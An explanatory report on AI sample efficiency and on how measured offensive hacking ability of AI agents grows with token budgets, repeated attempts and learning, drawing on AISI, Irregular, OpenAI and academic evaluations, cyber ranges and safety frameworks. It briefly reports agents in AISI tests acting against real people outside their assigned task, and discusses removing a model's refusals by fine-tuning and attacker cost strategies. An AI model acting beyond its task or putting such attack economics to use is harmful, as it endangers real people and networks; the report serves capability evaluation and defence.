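| Training material | Worked solutions | Exam attempts passed |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions written last | 1,100 | 42 |
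| Instructions written first | 3,359 | 22 |
| Instructions swapped between tasks | 3,359 | 0 |

Writing the instructions last seems to have produced nearly twice as many passes from a third of the examples. But those tasks were also harder, and the model saw each example about twice as often, so the order may not be the reason. The last row suggests that the model has to see which actions fit which instructions. That control was harsh, though, because it taught the model to ignore its instructions.

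The best of these models passed only 3.5% of its exam attempts, while the larger model passed 62.25%. The model trained on 3,359 ordinary examples improved from 11% to 62.5% on new tasks from the same generator, but very little of that improvement carried over to the exam, where it passed just 1.8% of its attempts. Schröder found more transfer on easier exercises written by people, where one trained model passed 41%, up from 15% before training.

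### Patel's million-fold gap

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel estimates that the leading models train on close to a million times as much data as a person takes in by adulthood. Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, which comes to roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood. The leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

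The ratio is 50,000 with 10 trillion tokens and 500,000 with 100 trillion. A million-fold gap would require 200 trillion tokens, so Patel's headline figure is at the high end of his range. This hardly affects the argument, since a 50,000-fold gap would be just as puzzling.

Patel gives other examples. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Self-driving cars have needed at least a thousand times more data, even if all 16 years of the teenager's life count as training. Companies pay hundreds of experts to write examples for each skill they want a model to have, including tidying up Word documents. Someone who can already program doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language.

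Patel suspects that models have improved mainly because their data has, and that they have become only a little more efficient at learning from it. He points out that openly available models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. Competitors can collect data by querying a leading model, but they can't copy its training methods that way. This evidence is indirect, because training methods also spread through papers and people who change jobs.

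### Would a bigger model need less data?

Larger models learn more from each token, and the brain has about 100 trillion synapses, compared with roughly 5 trillion parameters in Patel's estimate for a leading model. So perhaps models are just too small. Patel's answer uses the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022:

$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$L$ is the model's error in predicting the next token, $N$ is its number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are constants. If the model were infinitely large, the second term would be zero, so the third could grow by the second term's original value without raising the error.

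When a developer divides a fixed amount of computing between $N$ and $D$ in the best way, the second term is $\beta/\alpha$ times the third. Removing it therefore allows the third term to grow by a factor of $1+\beta/\alpha$, and the amount of data to shrink by a factor of

$$\left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}\approx 8.5$$

using the original values $\alpha=0.34$ and $\beta=0.28$. Patel rounds this to ten. Dividing a 50,000-fold gap by ten still leaves 5,000, so he concludes that people are on a different scaling curve.

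The calculation is correct, but it covers only the data needed to reach a given error in predicting text. A reader commenting on Dwarkesh Patel's site objected that people would do far worse than language models at predicting the next token, so this is an odd way to compare the two. Another pointed out that a small reduction in error might make a model much better at learning new tasks, in context or through reinforcement learning. The formula can't rule this out because it doesn't cover new tasks. It also assumes that the effects of model size and data add together, which researchers checked only on models much smaller than today's.

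### Evolution, shared training and learning in context

Patel disputes the common reply that evolution did people's pretraining, arguing that the genome is too small to hold what a model learns. He puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, while leading models take up terabytes. The genome would in fact fit in less than one gigabyte, since it has about 3 billion letters with two bits in each, and this strengthens his argument. He thinks evolution more likely supplied good learning rules and goals.

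But a small piece of knowledge can save a lot of experience. In the AutoResearchExam tests, a one-sentence hint gave Claude Opus 5 about 70% of the benefit of a long research run. A genome could similarly save a child a lot of trial and error by encoding a few useful assumptions, such as that objects still exist when out of sight.

People rely on prior knowledge when they learn quickly. In 2018, Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise ladders or monsters. Players then took more than 20 minutes to finish the game, up from under two. The experiment doesn't show how much of that knowledge comes from evolution and how much from childhood.

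Culture supplies prior knowledge too. The commenter orbital-decay, replying to crescit_eundo's Hacker News post *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026), argued that Patel was comparing a model with a whole society, not with one person. A student learns calculus quickly because generations of mathematicians worked out how to explain it. This explains how people get by on so few words, but not why models need so many more, since models are trained on the same textbooks.

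Pretraining also teaches a model far more than anyone learns from 200 million words, including dozens of languages and a good deal of law and medicine, and every copy of the model has that knowledge. If a model trained on 100 trillion tokens is used in a billion sessions, that is 100,000 training tokens per session. This can make extremely inefficient training profitable, as Patel agrees, but it doesn't make the model learn faster.

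None of these replies addresses Patel's example of the programming language, because a pretrained model also has plenty of prior knowledge. The commenter orbital-decay answers that the fair comparison is with learning in context, where a model can pick up a new programming language from a few examples. Results from games partly support this. GPT-6 Astra needed about half as many moves as a typical successful human player in unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games, but until recently models barely improved with practice at a long board game.

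In-context learning lasts only while the record stays in the model's context. It is therefore fairer to compare it with what a person learns in their first afternoon with a new language, and to compare training with what they still know a year later.

### Facts and what to count

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as experience. Patel accepts that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood if sights and sounds count. At 100 billion, the gap between models and people shrinks to 100- to 1,000-fold. No experiment can show whether evolution belongs in the human total, or whether to divide a model's pretraining among the tasks it can do. Chollet's definition of intelligence divides by both prior knowledge and experience, so relabelling pretraining as prior knowledge wouldn't by itself make a model look more efficient.

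Other parts of the disagreement are factual. Patel argues that sensory data can't be what makes people efficient, because blind and deaf people are just as intelligent with much less of it. This is good evidence that people don't need all of their sensory data, but blind and deaf people still learn a lot through their other senses.

The number of examples a pretrained model needs to gain a new skill permanently is also a factual question. Patel's evidence is the number companies buy, which may be far more than the minimum. A company can reasonably pay for a thousand examples even when a hundred would nearly be enough, if the skill will be used in billions of sessions. Better training methods can also reduce the number needed, as Gou and colleagues showed with software repairs.

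The answer matters most for work that is hard to simulate. An agent can learn to use a computer in simulated practice environments like the ones Amazon AGI Lab builds. If each attempt there takes little time and compute, an agent that needs many attempts can still learn the task. A court case may take a year to produce one verdict, and nobody can run it again to see whether a different argument would have won.

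## How much does measured hacking ability grow with more attempts and larger budgets?

An AI agent can attack a test computer repeatedly, and it's usually obvious whether an attempt worked. Scores on such tests rise steadily as agents get more tokens and more attempts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimates that giving leading models 20 times as many tokens raises the length of tasks they can reliably complete from about two hours of expert work to about 14. Much of this increase may come from having enough tokens to finish a long task, and nobody has measured how much comes from learning.

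### Fifty million tokens per attempt

Testers normally limit the tokens or turns an agent can use, assuming that a larger budget would change the results little. This assumption was reasonable when models got stuck early, but AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported in March 2026 that it seemed to have stopped holding for leading models around November 2025.

AISI did this work with Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. Each ran some of its own private tasks with much larger budgets than usual, up to 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Token totals like this include what the model reads as well as what it writes, so a model that rereads a long history every turn uses up its budget quickly. Recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. Older models also improved but levelled off sooner.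 All the models used the same type of harness, so the difference probably comes from the models themselves.

Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. That is about six tasks, if the share applies to AISI's full suite of 71. AISI ran only a handful of attempts at each task, which it says is too few to estimate success rates precisely. With better luck, agents could have solved one or two of those six within the smaller budget.

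### The same gain for every doubling

AISI found that success rises roughly with the logarithm of the budget:

$$s(B)=s(B_0)+g\,\log_2\frac{B}{B_0}$$

Here $s(B)$ is the share of attempts that succeed within $B$ tokens, $B_0$ is a starting budget, and $g$ is the gain from each doubling. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. Those budgets are about 4.6 doublings apart, so $g$ is 5.4 percentage points. The next 5.4 points would require another 50 million tokens, and a 50% success rate would require about 660 million in total.

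Irregular also proposed calculating the cost per success, the cost-of-pass measure described earlier, at a series of token limits. AISI and Irregular found that on difficult tasks this cost first falls and then rises as the limit increases. It starts high because almost nothing succeeds with a very low limit, and it rises again because much of the money at very high limits goes to attempts that have already taken a wrong turn and won't recover.

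The table continues AISI's example. It assumes that success follows the formula exactly, that an attempt stops when it succeeds, and that a million tokens cost 25 cents. That price is consistent with the average of around $10 that AISI paid per attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens.

| Token limit | Attempts that succeed | Average cost of an attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 3% | $0.37 | $13.50 |
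| 3 million | 8% | $0.73 | $8.90 |
| 10 million | 18% | $2.24 | $12.80 |
| 50 million | 30% | $9.70 | $32.30 |

The cost per success is lowest at a limit of about 3 million tokens. AISI suggests that testers can use this point to choose a budget without overspending, but it is a poor guide to the most a model can do. In the example, a tester who stopped there would report a success rate of 8% and miss the 30% reached at a higher limit.

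The low point is more useful for estimating what an attacker would spend, provided short attempts can succeed. The formula describes an average over many tasks. If a task takes 20 million tokens to complete, a thousand attempts of 3 million tokens each will all fail.

Individual attempts are still cheap. Each of AISI's cost less than $60, and Irregular's ranged from under a dollar for easier tasks to nearly $100 for a few of the hardest. Testing gets expensive because a reliable estimate requires many tasks and several attempts at each.

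### Time horizons on a small budget

AISI also tracks progress with a time horizon like METR's, but it uses the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time instead of 50%. The tasks are self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting security weaknesses. AISI timed experts on over a third of them and used experts' estimates for the rest.

To keep results comparable over time, AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task. On this budget, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), AISI estimated in November 2025 that the horizon of leading models was doubling every 8 months, and by February it had revised this to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends. METR's results for software tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

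The test was already too easy for these newer models. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five every time under that limit, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed it. Without the limit, AISI couldn't calculate a horizon.

### From two hours to 14

*More compute, more capability* describes a method AISI later found for estimating horizons at larger budgets. When the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, one recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours. The estimate for the leading models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours.

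Progress also appears faster with a larger budget. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If horizons doubled every 4.7 months on the smaller budget, they would double about every 2.9 months on the larger one.

The 14-hour figure is very uncertain. In May, the longest task in the suite took an expert 12 hours, so the estimate is probably longer than any task AISI tested. The change from 40 minutes to 4 hours is better supported because both times are well within the range of task lengths.

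A simple explanation for the longer horizons is that long tasks take more tokens. AISI looked up the fewest tokens that any agent had needed for each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. The number rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for one minute of human work, millions for an hour and billions for a week. (These are very round figures. AISI's fitted exponent of 0.7 to 1.0 implies that an hour-long task needs at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task.)

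If the number of tokens needed is proportional to the length of the task, a model with 20 times the budget could complete tasks up to 20 times as long without learning anything along the way. The horizons in AISI's study rose only six- or sevenfold, so having enough tokens to finish could explain the whole increase. This doesn't rule out learning, since an agent may need many tokens for a long task partly because it makes mistakes and has to recover from them.

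### Attacks on whole networks

A single exercise tests only part of what a real attack requires, so AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to complete a long chain of steps. The agent starts with access to the network. AISI notes that these ranges have lacked active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alerts.

The Last Ones is a 32-step range that imitates a small, weakly defended company network. An expert would need about 20 hours to complete it, and no model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. Mythos Preview was the first to succeed, in April 2026. In tests AISI reported in May, with budgets of up to 100 million tokens, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which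 no model had done before.

Ten attempts per model are too few to establish that Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones. But even a 30% chance of success per attempt would be enough for an attacker who could keep starting again, since five independent attempts would include at least one success 83% of the time.

Even budgets of this size don't reveal everything these models can do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compiles AISI's results on seven benchmarks covering software, mathematics, medicine, general expert knowledge and hacking. On the suite of 71 hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. The other two had levelled off, probably because Sonnet 4.5 was stuck and Mythos Preview had already completed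 most of the steps.

More tokens don't help on every task. On the medical questions in HealthBench, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. AISI thinks extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program, and little when feedback is weak.

### Longer work, corrected mistakes or luck?

AISI's curves don't distinguish between three ways an agent might break into a test network after using 40 million tokens. The task may have required that much work. The agent may have wasted 30 million tokens on a wrong idea, understood why it failed, and then succeeded. Or it may have tried unrelated ideas until one worked. The curves average over separate attempts, so making more attempts doesn't raise them, but an agent can still get lucky by trying many things within one attempt.

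McFadyen and colleagues broke down the progress between models into three parts. On the hacking suite, their estimates for a task of average difficulty imply the following changes from the oldest model, released in April 2025, to the newest, released a year later:

- The chance that a model could solve a task at least twice in five attempts rose by 49 percentage points.
- On tasks a model could solve, its success rate rose by 22 points.
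- On those same tasks, it needed only about a quarter as many output tokens.

This is a large improvement, but all three numbers could change this way if newer models knew more at the start, so they don't show whether a model learned from its mistakes during an attempt.

More direct evidence comes from the other benchmarks, where the researchers varied the feedback, which they didn't do for the hacking tasks. Six models could submit as many answers as they liked. The harness reported whether each answer was correct in half of the attempts and only acknowledged the submission in the other half. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, resubmitting raised success by 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 points without it.

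However, when models succeeded with feedback, they didn't reliably need fewer tries than without it. On Humanity's Last Exam and one of the software benchmarks, they used slightly more. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that feedback kept models searching rather than making the search faster, which is plausible because a model told that its answer is wrong has a reason to continue. But feedback may also have led models to solve harder problems, which take more tries, and this could hide some learning.

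The researchers also compared one long attempt with ten independent attempts that each had a tenth of the tokens. If models learned a lot over a long attempt, it should do better than ten fresh starts. On average, it did worse on all five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | One long attempt | At least one success in ten short attempts |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 67.3% | 70.1% |
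| TerminalBench (software) | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% |

This comparison probably underrates long attempts. The harness ended an attempt when a model kept submitting essentially the same answer, so many long attempts stopped with most of their tokens unused. Ten short attempts could use more of the total budget.

Newer models also seem to make better use of a long attempt. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did better on FrontierMath with one long attempt than with ten short ones, although the test included only 12 problems. In ByteDance's EdgeBench experiment, Opus 4.8 did better working continuously for 12 hours than starting fresh six times, partly because it could keep its unfinished work.

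A larger budget doesn't help an agent that fails to notice its mistake. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared spending on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, with spending on BOTS v1, a test of defensive security work. Success on Cybench rose with the budget. On BOTS v1, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score at a relatively low cost, and agents that spent more didn't necessarily do better. They often spent the extra money on more searches after missing the detail they needed.

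### Repeating an attempt or revising it

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring learning in hacking. It tested how much someone could improve an agent with a fixed amount of computing, eight hours on one high-end graphics processor, which costs less than $36. The agent used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an openly available model, and the main test was 36 exercises from a competition for high-school students.

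On average, the agent solved 58% of the exercises on a single attempt. The researchers compared several ways of using the budget. In repeated sampling, the agent made more independent attempts. In iterative refinement, it used its latest failure to revise its approach before trying again. Iterative refinement produced the largest improvement of all the methods they tried. They report that the budget could bring a relative improvement of more than 40%, which would mean solving over 81% of the exercises.

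Not all of the 40% gain comes from learning, because the comparison is with a single attempt, and extra attempts raise the score by luck alone, as with pass@k. The gap between refinement and repetition is smaller but is better evidence of learning. Even that gap could partly or wholly reflect variety, since revising the approach makes each attempt different from the last, which might help whether or not the agent drew the right lesson from its failure. A version that varied the approach without looking at the failure would have tested this.

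The model is also old and much weaker than current ones, and 36 exercises is a small test. Still, the result agrees with the Seq@K experiments, where revising after a failure often helped far more than making the same number of independent attempts. Tests based on independent attempts can therefore understate what an attacker could do with the same budget.

How much an attacker gains from more attempts and a larger budget depends on whether it can fail without consequences. Wei and colleagues distinguish between targets that an agent can reset or copy, where it can fail as often as its budget allows, and targets that change in response to a failed attempt. They assume the agent has only one chance against the second kind, so it has to do any learning beforehand on other material. That usually takes more computing, because someone first has to collect practice tasks and then test whether each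 change helped. A budget as small as eight hours therefore makes much less difference against these targets.

### Astra's first attempt and the next three

GPT-6 Astra, a recent model, scored higher with a few more attempts on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without seeing its source code. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% in one attempt and 68.7% within four.

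Sol gained slightly more percentage points than Astra, but the extra attempts removed only 29% of its failures, compared with 93% of Astra's. If Sol had had the same 55.9% chance on every task, four independent attempts would have raised its score to 96%. Its actual score was far lower, so it must have had almost no chance on many of the tasks. Most of Astra's failures were occasional misses on tasks it could do.

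OpenAI doesn't describe any feedback between the attempts. If the attempts were independent, as is usual for this kind of score, the gains measure how consistent the models are and aren't evidence of learning. Using a better model helped more than retrying with a weaker one, since Astra solved more tasks on its first attempt than Sol did in four.

A model's prior knowledge may also matter a good deal. ExploitBench asks models to turn known software vulnerabilities into working exploits, and Astra scored 100% on it, compared with 78.5% for Sol. OpenAI was concerned that the models might have seen material about those vulnerabilities in training, so it built a version from vulnerabilities found between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on that version and Sol 5.5%. The lower scores don't necessarily reflect a lack of prior exposure, since the newer version may be harder. Exposure is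 unlikely to explain Astra's lead over Sol, which was larger on the newer version.

Outside testers found a similar advantage. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. Astra did better than Sol on easy, medium and hard challenges, but it left most of the medium and hard ones unsolved, and neither model solved any in the most difficult category. At the same price per token, Astra's successful runs cost substantially less than Sol's. OpenAI's *path to astra* also describes Astra as significantly more token-efficient. A more token-efficient model can make more attempts for the same money, so its lead would be wider in a test with a fixed dollar budget than in one with a fixed number of attempts.

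### Zero Energy

AISI interrupted its highest-risk hacking tests in the summer of 2026 after agents with internet access acted against real people, outside their assigned task. It reported the incident in August. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most testing, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

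Two months later, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers didn't deliberately include a way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, with their cyber safeguards switched off, both Astra models succeeded in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

GPT-6.2 Astra had 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). GPT-6 Astra completed 11, and an infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which is strong evidence that its chance of success on this range is above about 78%. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, but a set-up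 error gave the model a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

Extra attempts can't raise a score of 12 out of 12, and they didn't help Sol, which failed every time. On this range, the choice of model mattered far more than the number of attempts. Since nobody had planted a route, the Astra models must have done some exploring. They may also have learned a lot from failed approaches, but their success rates aren't enough to show that. A record of how many approaches each model tried, and whether it repeated its mistakes, would be much more informative.

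Thesis9 also points out that no security team was watching the network. An agent could therefore fail hundreds of times and lose only time and tokens. A defender who notices a failed attempt can shut the agent out, so an agent that needs many failures to find a way in may never get to use what it has learned. AISI said in May that it was adding active defences to its ranges.

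## What does fast learning change in judging whether a model is dangerous?

AI developers test new models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. These tests measure what a model can do when tested, so a low score may be falsely reassuring if the model can learn quickly afterwards. How much this matters depends largely on how often an attacker can fail and try again.

### The argument from learning after release

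Epoch AI raised this worry when it launched its board game test. Spelled out, the argument has four steps and a conclusion:

1. A test before release measures a model's ability at one moment, with one budget and one harness.
2. After release, the model or its users can add to that ability through practice.
3. The addition can be large enough to turn a harmless model into a dangerous one.
4. The test gives no warning of this, because it doesn't measure how fast the model learns.
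5. A low score therefore doesn't show that the model will stay safe.

A test result can go out of date quickly. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model completed The Last Ones, a simulated company network, in 3 of 10 attempts and failed to complete Cooling Tower. By May, AISI had tested a newer version, which did better on both. With so few attempts, luck could explain much of the difference, but AISI concluded that later versions of one model can meaningfully change its estimates. AISI was testing a different version, though, so this wasn't a case of a released model learning by itself.

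A released model loses what it learned in context when the record of that context is deleted, but people can save and share the record. One attacker's discovery could then spare many others the work, much as a one-sentence hint gave Claude Opus 5 most of the benefit of a long research run.

Wei's *The “Bubble” of Risk* lists five ways an attacker could improve an agent: repeating attempts, allowing longer ones, revising the instructions after failures, training the agent on its own successes, and changing how it plans and uses tools. Only the training requires access to the weights or to a service that adjusts them. Wei thinks hacking suits this kind of improvement because an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in worked, and because ransomware alone brings in more than a billion dollars a year, enough to pay for a lot of computing.

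The size of the gain is much less certain. In Epoch AI's board game, practice has only recently begun to help. In Axios's *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said the company's agents had overtaken every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. The agents had extra training and help from human experts, and it isn't clear how much each contributed. OpenAI has also trained a model specifically for security work, which its *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes as a major leap in finding and fixing software flaws. However, few attackers could match OpenAI's resources.

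### How far could extra training take gpt-oss?

OpenAI tried to measure this kind of gain in August 2025, before it released the weights of gpt-oss. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further, and the developer can't recall them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore acted as an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's reinforcement learning methods to remove the model's refusals and then make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

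The model's biology scores rose substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing to answer. It was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It scored below OpenAI's o3 model on all but one of the company's own biology tests, and about the same as o3 on outside tests.

The training helped much less with hacking. The researchers trained the model on 264 competition exercises and tested it on harder ones from professional competitions. Its score rose by less than the measurement uncertainty and stayed below o3's. Neither model completed any of the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues found that most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon. The original model had never refused these exercises, so removing refusals didn't help.

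OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its threshold for high risk in both fields, and these results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss. Testing a model after deliberate training directly addresses the worry about learning, and is much more informative than testing only the released version. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have brought out the model's full capability. They had fairly little training data, none of it involving previously unknown flaws in real software, and they used a simple harness. The result may also not apply to stronger models. If general weaknesses were limiting gpt-oss, a model without them might gain more from the same training.

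They also estimated what repetition alone could do. They fitted the curve

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on one attempt and $\alpha$ allows for attempts that resemble each other. With $\alpha=1$ this is the ordinary formula for independent attempts. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, 100 attempts would be worth only ten independent ones. Using the fitted values, they estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set.

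That estimate assumes the model learns nothing from one attempt to the next. An agent that could learn from its failures might need far fewer attempts, as the experiments with iterative refinement suggest.

### When failure is free and when it ends the attack

According to Wallace and colleagues, a well-resourced attacker could make hundreds of attempts in a private environment, for example when searching open-source code for flaws. Needing that many attempts would probably deter someone trying to go unnoticed on a live system.

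The two models from the earlier program-repair example show how much this matters. Suppose Model A has a 10% chance of breaking in on every attempt, while Model B starts at 5% and gains five percentage points after each failure. After each failure, there is also a chance $d$ that the defenders notice and shut the attacker out for good. A model with a fixed chance $p$ then gets in eventually with probability

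$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)d}$$

B's chance has to be added up attempt by attempt, because it changes.

| Chance that a failure ends the attack | Model A gets in | Model B gets in |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 69% | 81% |
| 20% | 36% | 45% |
| 50% | 18% | 16% |
| 100% | 10% | 5% |

If failures never end the attack, both models eventually succeed, and B's learning only saves time and money. If each failure has a small chance of ending the attack, B's learning gives it a clear advantage. If half of all failures end the attack, B does slightly worse than A, because it rarely gets to use what it has learned.

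Fast learning would matter more on tasks where a model's chance of success starts near zero, since retrying without learning would then help very little. GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have faced many such tasks on SRE-Bench. A model that could learn to do such tasks from its failed attempts would be much more dangerous than it first appeared.

An attacker can also practise on a copy of the target to avoid the risk of being shut out. If the copy is perfect, the attacker can fail there as often as the budget allows and use only the working attack on the real target. This is realistic for open-source software, which anyone can download, and for many commercial products, which anyone can buy. A particular company's network is much harder to copy, because an outsider doesn't know how the company has configured its computers or what its monitoring will detect.

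The owner of a private network can make a far better copy to practise on than an attacker can. In July 2026, AISI had several leading models look for weaknesses in a copy of its research platform that had the same defences and detection systems as the original. Every model found something worth fixing. Practising on copies may therefore help defenders of private networks more than attackers, but with public software both sides have the same copy.

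### Test networks with active defenders

Most hacking tests correspond to the top row of the table, because nobody is defending the network. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested the same simulated networks with and without AI defenders. The defenders could strengthen the computers' security settings, watch for intrusions and respond during the attack. The researchers tried one defender at a bottleneck in the network, a separate defender on every computer, and a single defender controlling all the computers.

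In one-hour sessions on two test networks, with 6 and 30 computers, the attacking agent captured every target when there was no defender and none against the most effective defence. On a more realistic network modelled on military intelligence work, it took over all 16 computers without a defender and none with one. On a company network, a defender slowed it to about a third of its previous speed and reduced the number of computers it took over by 45%.

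These are large effects, but they don't show how much the attacker lost by being noticed. A defender that closes a security hole stops even an attacker that makes no mistakes. In the military scenario, existing security measures also helped sustain the defence. The research team included a security company and a company that sells cyber ranges, both of which benefit if defended ranges become widely used.

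The chance that a failure ends an attack depends on how well the defender responds as well as on how quickly it detects the attacker. On the company network, a smaller defending model detected the attack ten times as fast as Claude Opus 4.6 did, but it didn't change stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker gained control of 11 of the 13 computers, as many as with no defence.

*Synthetic APTs* (2026) measures detection more directly. Its defending agent starts 30 minutes before the attacker. The researchers record what triggers the first detection and how much time has passed since the attacker's first observable action. If testers also counted the failures before each detection, they could estimate where a real network belongs in the table.

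The strongest current models may not need to fail many times before they succeed. Two Astra models solved AISI's Zero Energy range, so an ordinary test already shows the danger, and how they learn after release hardly matters in judging them. Learning after release is relevant to models like GPT-5.6 Sol, which didn't solve the range but could still improve with better tools or more training.

### Biology, where each trial takes a laboratory

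An agent attacking a copy of a program may learn the result of an attempt within seconds, and its user can run hundreds of attempts at once. A biology experiment can take days and needs materials, equipment and someone who can do the work. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that these physical bottlenecks still hold back misuse in biology far more than in hacking.

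Two studies show the difference between advice and results. In one, non-experts using an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable procedure for a virology task, compared with people who had only the internet. The other, reported by Hong and colleagues in February 2026, was a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

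The laboratory trial is better evidence about what novices can do, because they had to make the experiments work. But a trial of this size could miss a modest benefit, so it doesn't prove that the models gave no help. The models date from mid-2025 and are now well behind the best. The trial also tested people with an AI assistant, so it shows little about how fast a model could learn from its own laboratory results.

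Slow experiments protect against models that need many of them. If each biology experiment takes ten days, a model that needs five in a row instead of 30 finishes 250 days sooner. In hacking, the same improvement might save only a few hours, and an attacker can often make up for slow learning with more attempts. So although slow experiments make biology safer for now, sample efficiency could eventually matter more there than in hacking.

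Models can also reduce the number of trials by rejecting poor candidates on a computer. According to CSIS, in August 2026 researchers used AI to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, made and tested nearly 300, and got 16 that worked. The researchers were experts with a well-equipped laboratory and specially trained models, so this is weak evidence about what a novice could do. It is stronger evidence that AI could help people who already have a laboratory run fewer experiments.

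Developers sometimes leave hazardous biology out of a model's training data so the model never learns it. In October, AISI reported that this worked for openly available protein models but that the effect might not last if the models were trained further. For these models, a low score after filtering may be a poor guide to what a skilled user could add.

### What the safety frameworks count

Most leading developers have published a framework that sets capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise extra safeguards. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, compares its members' hacking thresholds. Most of these thresholds amount to one of two conditions: the model helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or it carries out whole attacks by itself.

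| Developer | Example of a threshold |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Helps a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them |
| Meta | Automatically takes over a company-sized network with good security |
| Microsoft | Helps people of low to medium skill carry out highly destructive attacks |
| OpenAI | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws |

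None of the thresholds in the comparison specifies a number of attempts or a budget, so it is unclear whether a model that takes over a protected network once in a hundred attempts would meet Meta's condition. Meta is more specific about attacks on newly discovered flaws, which must be reliable and happen before defenders can find and fix the flaw. This sets a time limit, but it varies from one flaw to another.

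This vagueness is partly sensible, because a fixed limit of, say, ten attempts would be far too low for open-source software and too high for a closely watched network. But if developers don't state which situation they have in mind, two of them could test equally capable models and reach opposite conclusions while following their own frameworks.

The Frontier Model Forum describes three stages of testing before release. Developers often test a model before adding safeguards to find its maximum ability, again with safeguards, and once more close to release to catch any improvement from the last stages of training. The forum also recommends monitoring after release, mainly to check whether the safeguards still work.

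Developers may adjust a model's training, instructions or tools to bring out its full ability in a test. The forum acknowledges that developers have no standard way of doing this, which makes their results hard to compare. Because a single test is unlikely to settle whether a model has reached a threshold, the forum recommends basing decisions on several kinds of evidence, though nobody yet knows which combination would be enough.

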